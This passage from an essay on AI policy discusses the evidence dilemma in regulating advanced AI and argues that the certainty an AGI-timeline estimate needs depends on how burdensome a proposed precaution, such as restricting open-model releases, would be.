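The other reply is that governments have to make decisions before the evidence is conclusive. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma: acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. A government that does nothing is also relying on an estimate, and it owes the public an explanation for it.

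How accurate the estimate must be depends on how burdensome the action is. Suppose three advisers put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 2.6%, 8% and 50%. They would all support a precaution that is worthwhile even at a 1% chance, such as funding better measurements of what AI can do, but they would disagree about one that is worthwhile only above 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example, restricting the release of open models, is of the second kind because it would burden many people and companies. Their objection is therefore strongest for burdensome measures, where the choice depends on which adviser is right.
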